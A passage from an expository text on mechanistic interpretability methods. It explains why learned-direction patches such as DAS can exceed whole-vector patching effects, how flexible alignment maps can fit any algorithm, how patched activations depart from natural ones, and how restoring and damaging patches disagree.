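At 45 degrees, the best direction's effect is 1.207 times the whole vector's. As the angle approaches 90 degrees, the whole-vector effect shrinks to 0, but the best direction's effect doesn't. The dormant-pathway example is the case at exactly 90 degrees, where the whole vector gives 0 and the diagonal gives 0.5. Smaller angles give much milder versions of the same discrepancy.

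### How the training objective affects the result

DAS normally uses a cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the source's answer becomes more probable. Training can therefore favour a direction that makes the model more confident in that answer than it was in the source run.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They kept the 1,168 combinations of model and task that had enough test pairs and where switching the input had a clear effect. They began at the last position after the final block, where a whole-vector patch always gives a recovery of exactly 1.

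From the same random starting directions, they trained DAS with different objectives:

| Objective | Recovery (median for each model) |
|---|---|
| Make the source's answer as probable as possible (cross-entropy) | 1.64 to 3.00 |
| Match the source run's next-token probabilities | 0.91 to 1.06 |

Cross-entropy DAS exceeded a recovery of 1 in 1,103 of the 1,168 cases. With a third objective, which penalised the squared distance from the effect of switching the input, the median distance from full recovery was 3.0%. The models, prompts and starting points were the same, so the objective largely determined the size of the effect. The third objective's near-full recovery isn't independent evidence of a better representation, because training aimed for a recovery of 1.

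On tasks with two possible answers, the angle formula also predicted the largest possible effect well, with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6% depending on the model. These figures exclude Gemma-2-9B, which limits its logits in an unusual way. The median angle was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives a maximum recovery of about 3.3. Most of the change in the vector was therefore nearly perpendicular to the direction that affects the output.

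An opposing feature could instead explain the excess. In CausalGym's agreement tasks, the choice of noun was one candidate, but it doesn't explain the excess. On the rebuilt pairs described earlier, which changed only grammatical number, DAS still exceeded 1 in all 84 cases, with medians of 1.20 to 2.14, compared with 1.17 to 2.09 on the original pairs.

### At sites inside the network

At earlier layers, the effect of a whole-vector patch isn't known in advance, so Tanyel and Ayvaz measured it at every site they compared in the six smallest models, which have up to 1 billion parameters. The change in the input reached 18,221 sites. DAS had a significantly larger effect than the whole-vector patch at 16,489 of them, by a median of 0.14 in recovery.

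A whole-vector patch could have too little effect because the information at one word works only together with information at another. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore patched each site both alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and in the second case measured how much the site added. They call the better of the two results the site's effect in the best context. At 4,300 sites, this effect was not significantly above zero, although DAS still had an effect. Most of the DAS effects were small, with a median recovery of 0.04, but one in ten was above 0.43.

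Much of the excess came from changes in attention. At the verb "cherished" in the earlier film review, the whole-vector patch at layer 10 had little effect, but DAS gave a recovery of 0.86. The DAS patch made later positions attend more to the verb. When Tanyel and Ayvaz fixed all later attention weights at their base values, the DAS effect fell to 0.09. Across all sites, fixing attention removed 58% of the total excess but kept 90% of the total whole-vector effect.

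The objective mattered here too. DAS came close to each site's whole-vector effect when they trained it to match that effect. They also tried two directions without training a patch, the average difference between the two classes and the average gradient. Outside the IOI tasks, these gave 0.88 and 0.93 times the total whole-vector effect, and the direction halfway between them gave 2.11 times that effect. A patch can therefore exceed the whole-vector effect without training, but an objective that rewards larger effects favours directions that do so.

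### CausalGym and a sentiment direction

These results affect how we should read some published comparisons, such as CausalGym, which ranks methods on 29 grammatical tasks by how strongly their patches move the output. The median DAS score was 2.1 to 3.1 times the whole-vector score, depending on the model, but this may not mean that DAS isolates the grammatical feature better.

The released code passed the base and source token positions in the wrong order, which affected 19 of the tasks. After Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected this error, scores for probes and differences of averages rose to near the whole-vector level on those tasks, while DAS stayed above that level on all 19.

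They then recreated the comparison in six models. Even in its best context, the whole-vector patch had about the same effect at the places DAS chose as at the places where whole-vector patching worked best. Nearly all of DAS's lead was therefore an effect that a whole-vector patch couldn't produce at the same places, rather than a result of finding better places to patch.

CausalGym also subtracts each method's score on a control task with arbitrary labels, to correct for the method's ability to learn almost any target. By this measure, DAS beat the whole vector on the median task in only two of nine model sizes, both very small. However, some of the benchmark's conclusions about where information travels still hold. In Pythia-1b, Tanyel and Ayvaz confirmed the path that CausalGym had inferred for words such as "ever", which normally need a negative word like "no" earlier in the sentence.

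Tigges and colleagues reported a score of 109.8% for a sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4b, at a site where a whole-vector patch must give exactly 100%. A new run of their code gave 114.7%, but the interval ran from 85.0% to 137.4%, so the direction may not score higher than the whole vector.

### A check for learned effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone who reports the effect of a learned direction:

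1. Measure the effect of a whole-vector patch at the same site, in its best context, and give an interval for it.
2. Divide the learned effect by this value. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that training chose, and don't treat it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If the whole-vector effect isn't clearly above zero but the learned effect is, don't conclude that the model uses the site.

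In every case, they also repeat the learned patch with attention fixed. The table applies this to the film review and to a second prompt, which ends in "I felt very". All the values are recoveries:

| Site | Whole vector, best context | DAS | DAS with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Last position, after the final block | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
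| "very", layer 12 (second prompt) | about 0 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

The second row has a ratio of 8.5, and almost all the excess comes from attention. In the last row, DAS gets nearly halfway to the source's answer at a site where patching the whole vector has almost no effect, and holding attention fixed doesn't explain this. The check takes at most five patched runs per test pair, so it takes little compute compared with training.

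A ratio near 1 doesn't prove that the direction is right. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, the illusory direction has the same effect as the whole vector, so it would pass. Conversely, their well-supported residual-stream direction had a larger effect than the whole vector. The check measures how much of an effect the whole-vector patch can account for. Evidence about the direction itself has to come from elsewhere, such as the heads that write and read it.

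The comparison is also valid only if the patch should produce the source's answer. In RAVEL, a patch should change one attribute and keep the others, so higher accuracy than the whole-vector patch is not a warning sign.

### Limits and cases without an excess

The sum rule is a first-order approximation, and it describes the last position much better than earlier sites. Inside the network, predicted and actual excess were only moderately correlated across sites, with an average rank correlation of 0.62. At 4,894 sites, at least one DAS run exceeded the predicted maximum, mostly through attention. These errors don't undermine the check, because the measured comparison with the whole vector doesn't depend on the approximation.

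The study covers only base models, not instruction-tuned ones. Its tests inside the network used single directions rather than larger subspaces, and covered only three tasks for the larger models. The best context adds only one other part of the sentence, so it can miss information that depends on three or more parts together.

The excess isn't universal either. It vanishes in theory if the change between the runs points in the same direction as the gradient, because no other direction can then do better. Tanyel and Ayvaz also found exceptions in practice:

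- In some tasks, the base answer was always "ever", but the models gave it a median probability of only 0.003 to 0.006. Cross-entropy offers little reward for making such an unlikely word even less likely, so DAS often stopped short of the largest possible effect and sometimes didn't exceed the whole vector.
- In an IOI task with twenty names, even the best single direction had less effect than the whole vector in every model. DAS exceeded the whole vector once it could use 16 or more dimensions.
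- When the test sentences had a different construction or template from the training sentences, the excess often disappeared. Testing on new examples of the same kind usually didn't remove it.

### Alignment maps that can fit almost anything

The rotation in DAS can find only flat subspaces, but more flexible functions could replace it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of allowing such functions in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They call the function, whether a rotation or something more flexible, the alignment map.

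They prove that if the map can be any invertible function, a perfect match exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always lead to different hidden vectors.
- At every layer, some hidden vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order.
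- The network solves the task.

Swapping coordinates between two runs usually gives a combination that no single input would produce. An unrestricted map can act as a huge lookup table, converting each of these combinations into whatever hidden vector makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The patches then succeed because of the map, so their success is not evidence about which algorithm the network uses.

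Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. On the equality task from the original DAS experiments, rotations worked much less well at the third layer than at earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network kept its intermediate results. A flexible nonlinear map worked almost perfectly at every layer, so the difference between layers disappeared. The nonlinear map also reached over 80% accuracy in networks with random weights.

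The IOI experiments used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and an algorithm with one intermediate variable, the order of the names. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet a nonlinear map matched the algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size. The untrained models can't solve the task, so this result goes beyond what the theorem guarantees. High accuracy with a flexible map therefore can't show that a model has learned an algorithm.

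In practice, none of the maps matched the equality network to an algorithm that copies the first object, and accuracy stayed around 50%. Sutter and colleagues think their nonlinear map was too small, since the network does seem to encode the object's identity.

One answer is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, a linear map came close to a perfect match only after full training, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's own ability to do the task. Such a map is much more informative than one that succeeds before training begins. But this restriction assumes that the model represents the variable linearly, so the map will miss features that are represented nonlinearly.

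Researchers can also try maps of increasing complexity and report the accuracy of each. Simpler maps became sufficient as the 410-million-parameter model learned the IOI task, so the complexity needed for a good match may be informative. Researchers have long faced a similar choice with probes, because a complex probe can memorise a property that the model doesn't use. They have tried control tasks and complexity penalties, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

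Testing on new data helps too, because the theorem only proves that a perfect map exists, and limited examples may not be enough to learn it. But the maps for random networks succeeded on held-out examples of the same kind, so new names or sentence templates would be a harder test. Running the same search on a randomly initialised copy of the model would show how much accuracy the map can produce by itself.

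Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't prevent the other problems, since patching a single direction can activate a dormant pathway or have a larger effect than patching the whole vector. With nonlinear maps, the effects of the parts no longer have to add up to the effect of the whole, but a whole-vector patch at the same site still measures how far the source run's state moves the output, and it requires no trained map.

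## Does mixing two runs create effects that neither run has?

A whole-vector patch is a useful reference because the model computed the inserted vector on a real text. But the rest of the patched layer comes from the base run, and there may be no text that produces this combination. A feature-level patch has the same problem, and it can also create a vector that the model never computes for any text.

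### Two mismatches in one film review

The earlier review was "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". Suppose the source prompt has "awful" instead of "sweet" and "hated" instead of "cherished", and we patch the verb at layer 10.

A whole-vector patch inserts the vector for "hated" into a text that still contains "sweet". This resembles the sentence "I thought this movie was sweet, I hated it", but in that sentence the vector at "hated" could include information from "sweet". The patched vector is also natural, but it was produced in a different context and could include information from "awful" instead.

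A patch along one direction changes only part of the vector at "cherished". The result may be close to the vector for some other verb, or unlike anything the model normally computes. The patched vector also doesn't match its context, because "sweet" is still in place, although this mismatch may be smaller than with a whole-vector patch because less of the vector changes.

For the whole-vector patch, an experimenter can estimate the effect of the mismatch by running the model on the hybrid sentence. If the logits are about the same as in the patched run, the leftover trace of "awful" hardly matters. For a patch along a trained direction, there may be no equivalent sentence to run.

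### How far patched vectors are from natural ones

Suppose a model's natural vectors fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). The source vector (1, 0) and the base vector (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Copying only the first coordinate from the source into the base gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that if the natural vectors fill any convex region, meaning one without dents or holes, some coordinate patch will leave it unless the region is a box lined up with the coordinate axes.

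The paper measures the problem in Llama-based models for three methods: adding average differences (as Feng and Steinhardt did), replacing vectors with SAE reconstructions, and Boundless DAS. Its main measure is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one cloud must move to turn it into another. Each patched vector has a natural counterpart with the properties that the patch should produce. The baseline is the distance between the original vectors and these counterparts, and all three methods exceeded it.

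The SAE result applies to patches that insert the reconstruction and delete the error. An SAE patch that keeps the error and edits a few coefficients could stay much closer to the natural vectors.

### When does the distance matter?

Some departures are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the vector by a matrix that maps the added part to zero, that part can't affect the result. If later layers respond only to the sign of a number, changing it from 0.9 to 0.2 makes no difference, even if 0.2 never occurs naturally alongside the rest of the vector. Whether a departure is harmless also depends on the claim being tested, because a change that doesn't affect the final answer can still mislead someone studying the layers in between.

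A harmful departure activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive for natural inputs of that kind. (The dormant pathways described earlier are one case.) The paper illustrates this with a small network that computes three hidden numbers from a vector (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄), replacing negative results with 0:

unit 1 = 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5

unit 2 = h₂ − 0.5

unit 3 = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

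If the three units sum to more than 0, the network answers "A". The average A vector minus the average B vector is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the last two rows show what happens when an experimenter adds this difference to the B vectors:

| Vector | Units 1, 2 and 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
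| First B after the patch: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after the patch: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the answer to "A", but the first does so entirely through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural vector. A researcher who looked only at the answers would count both as successes.

As a check, the paper proposes moving the patched vector to the nearest point between the natural A vectors. This gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the sum is 0, and the paper concludes that the original effect came from the departure. But this point is the average of the two A vectors, and the network doesn't classify it as "A" either. The check also removes the effect of the second patch, which didn't activate any unusual unit. A point between natural vectors need not be natural, so failing this check is weak evidence of a hidden pathway.

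A hidden pathway can also affect the output in only some contexts, so testing a patch on one kind of prompt can easily miss it. In an extended version of the network with a third answer, "C", the first patch still produces "A" in some contexts but produces "C" in others, where no natural A or B vector would.

### Training patches to stay close to natural states

To reduce these departures, the paper adds a term to the DAS loss. For each patch, it finds natural inputs that already have the variable values the patch should produce, and averages their vectors to get a target. The new loss is

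loss = DAS loss + ε × ½ × (squared distance to the target − cosine similarity with the target)

where ε sets the weight of the new term. With Boundless DAS on a model with 7 billion parameters, small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering accuracy.

The paper also tests a version that applies the new term only to the trained subspaces and drops the DAS loss. On artificial data with ten classes, this version reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy remained above 99%. It also transferred better than ordinary DAS when trained on one group of classes and tested on another.

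The method needs natural examples of the desired combination, which don't always exist. For example, no real city is just like Paris except for being in Asia. Averaging could also cause the problem seen in the small network, where the average of two A vectors no longer counted as "A". The loss penalises harmless departures as well as harmful ones, and even a small departure can activate a hidden pathway.

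### More than the full effect in Pythia-410m

A whole-vector patch can't create an unnatural vector at the patched site, but it can have an effect that neither run has. Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the adjective and the verb in film reviews like the one above. In Pythia-410m, this restored 120.3% of the full input effect at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15, so the mixed run moved the answer further than the source run did. The lower ends of the intervals were at least 104%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In the six other models they tested, the highest values after the first layer were between 98.3% and 100.0%.

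The two words are the only difference between the prompts, so patching them before the first layer must give exactly 100%. By layer 14, other positions have picked up information from them, and the patch leaves those positions in their base state. Giving them their source vectors as well would complete the layer and bring recovery back from about 1.2 to 1. There are at least two ways this could happen:

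| Patch at layer 14 | Other positions oppose the source's answer by themselves | They oppose it only together with the two words |
|---|---|---|
| The two words | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| All other positions | −0.2 | 0 |
| Entire layer | 1 | 1 |

In the first case, the effects are additive, so a recovery above 1 doesn't prove there is an interaction. Patching only the other positions would distinguish the two cases.

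Signals that normally cancel can cause a similar error within one vector. Suppose the output is h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, and h₁ always equals h₂ in natural runs. The base vector (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1, and the source vector (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Copying only h₂ from the source into the base also gives −1, which is full recovery, although h₁ and h₂ together never affect the output of a natural run. A whole-vector patch would copy both signals, so they would still cancel. But if the two signals were at different token positions, a whole-vector patch at one position would copy only one of them, and they would no longer cancel.

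### Why restoring and damaging disagree

Interactions between a component and the rest of the model also explain why patches in opposite directions can give different results. Let *M* be the patched component, and let Y be the output measure. Then the two patches measure

damage = Y(clean run) − Y(clean run with *M* from the corrupted run)

restoration = Y(corrupted run with *M* from the clean run) − Y(corrupted run)

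interaction = damage − restoration

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) calls the damage the natural indirect effect (NIE) and the restoration the pure indirect effect (PIE). The names vary, and Judea Pearl originally defined the NIE as what this paper calls the PIE.

The table shows both effects when *M* and the rest of the model each have the value 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run:

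| Output measure | Damage (NIE) | Restoration (PIE) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| M + rest | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| M × rest | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The larger of M and rest | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The last two rows put numbers on the "both" and "either" circuits from Heimersheim and Nanda's illustration.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove a limit on the size of the interaction:

|interaction| ≤ change in M × change in the rest × greatest curvature

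The curvature measures how quickly the slope of the output changes between the runs. If the output is a linear function of the activations between the runs, the curvature is 0 and so is the interaction. For a whole-vector patch, "the rest" means the other positions in the same layer. If the patch covers a complete cut, nothing outside it carries a difference between the runs, so patching in either direction gives the full effect and the interaction is again 0.

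### How large is the disagreement?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched every attention head in several models in both directions and ranked the heads by each effect. These are the correlations between the two rankings in GPT-2 small, where 1 means the same order:

| Task and change to the prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, singular or plural | 0.996 |
| IOI, the two names swapped | 0.919 |
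| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Choosing a later year | 0.513 |
| IOI, no repeated name | 0.509 |

The rankings agreed well when the prompts were nearly identical, as expected from the limit on the interaction. Correlations were much lower in some larger models, falling to 0.15 for IOI in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for years in GPT-2 XL.

A head's measured importance can depend heavily on the direction of patching. In the IOI version without a repeated name, restoring one name mover head raised the logit difference by 2.575, while damaging it lowered the difference by only 0.294. The head ranked first by restoration but twelfth by damage.

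Nine heads that help detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. All nine were in the top 26 when ranked by the effect of damaging them, but only one was when ranked by the effect of restoring it. Restoring one such head has little effect because the other heads it works with remain corrupted.

Groups of heads interact too. Replacing the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads with values from the corrupted run lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit pushed the model toward the right answer when the circuit was intact but away from it when the circuit was corrupted.

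Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction as a diagnostic instead of trying to remove it. Using only the restoration effect would miss the heads that detect repetition. Using nearly identical prompts shrinks the interaction but can hide the same heads. When the prompts only swapped the two names, all four induction heads (a subset of the nine) dropped out of the top 26 heads ranked by damage.

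A negative interaction may mean that other components can replace a head, and a positive interaction may mean that the head depends on them. The sign doesn't identify those components, so finding them still requires patching heads together.

These experiments patched single heads and groups of heads, not whole residual-stream vectors. They show that mixing runs can greatly change a component's apparent importance, but they don't measure how often this happens with whole-vector patches.

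### Redundancy and self-repair

Several components can carry the same signal, so that neither run needs any particular one of them. Suppose the model answers "yes" when the sum of two carriers is positive and "no" when it is negative:

| Run | First carrier | Second carrier | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −1 | −1 | −2 | no |
| Source | 2 | 2 | 4 | yes |
| Base, first carrier patched | 2 | −1 | 1 | yes |
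| Base, first carrier removed | 0 | −1 | −1 | no |
| Source, first carrier removed | 0 | 2 | 2 | yes |

Patching either carrier changes the base answer, but removing only one carrier never changes the answer in either run. The patched run also contains the combination 2 and −1, which neither prompt produces.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves a general version of this result for models that add up the contributions of their carriers. Patching a carrier changes the output by its contribution in the source run minus its contribution in the base run, here 3. Removing it from the base run changes the output by the size of its base contribution, here 1. Neither effect bounds the size of the other, so patching can suggest that a component matters a lot while removal suggests that the model doesn't need it.

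When removing a component has little effect, researchers have often explained this by self-repair, in which other components change their behaviour to compensate. Wang and colleagues found backup name movers in the IOI circuit by disabling the main name movers. Later researchers found that other layers can compensate for a disabled attention layer, and named this the Hydra effect.

Khemais's result can be explained without self-repair, because the second carrier in the table has the same value whether or not the first is present. Evidence of self-repair therefore has to show that another component's contribution changes after the removal. Vaidyanathan and colleagues disabled the main name movers and found such a change in some backup heads but not in others. The damage effect of one backup head rose from 0.05 to 0.31, but it hardly changed for three of the four backup heads that behave most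 like name movers.

Real transformers satisfy the theorem's assumptions only approximately, because removing a head also changes the input of the MLP in the same layer. Khemais tested small transformers on artificial tasks, with 39 choices of what to remove. The larger this interaction was, the worse the additive model predicted the result, with a rank correlation of −0.83.

### Checks for mixing effects

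The simplest check is to patch each run into the other and report the two effects separately. For one DAS direction at "cherished", patching from positive reviews into negative ones moved the answer by only 0.03 of the full distance. DAS averaged 0.86 there over both ways of patching and three training runs, which doesn't show the difference between the two ways.

The average effect of patching in both directions can also be high when the patch carries no information specific to its source. Suppose a score is −2 for a correct solution and +2 for a wrong one, and patching in either direction brings it to 0. Each patch has moved the score halfway towards that of its source, even though both may only have erased the model's judgement.

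Du, Rossi and Hu (2026), in *RouteVerify*, tested for this in nine mixture-of-experts models, in which a router chooses which of several MLPs process each token. The models judged whether a step in a mathematical solution was correct, while Du and colleagues patched in activations from other solutions, called sources. They kept the base solution fixed and compared a correct source with a wrong one. Patching the router scores in every layer affected the judgements of all nine models, but the source's correctness made a clear difference in only one. When they instead patched residual-stream vectors at one layer and the last token, the source's correctness made a clear difference in eight.

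Du and colleagues also ran the norm-matched random control, which tests whether the size of the change alone explains the effect. The router patches rarely carried correctness, but they had a larger effect than the random patches in all nine models. Having a larger effect than a norm-matched random patch therefore doesn't show that a patch carries the hypothesised feature, or that it avoids mixing effects.

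Measuring a vector's distance from natural states can reveal that it is unusual, but a whole-vector patch always passes this check at the patched site because it copies the vector exactly from the source run. The experimenter should therefore also measure the vectors in later layers, where information from the two runs has mixed. A large distance there is a reason to investigate further, but it does not prove that there is a hidden pathway.

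Patching several positions together tests directly whether their effects depend on one another:

interaction = effect of both together − effect of the first alone − effect of the second alone

In the film review, the separate effects of "sweet" and "cherished" at layer 2 add up to roughly the effect of the whole layer, so there is little sign that the two words interact there.

In the six small models that Tanyel and Ayvaz mapped, patching a second part of the sentence usually added little. Where a site had a larger effect in combination with another part than alone, the median gain in recovery was only 0.002. But many of the prompt pairs were closely matched, so interactions could be larger between prompts that differ more. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, because even ten sites have 1,013 combinations of two or more. Experimenters therefore have to choose which sites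 to patch together based on a hypothesis about what those sites do.
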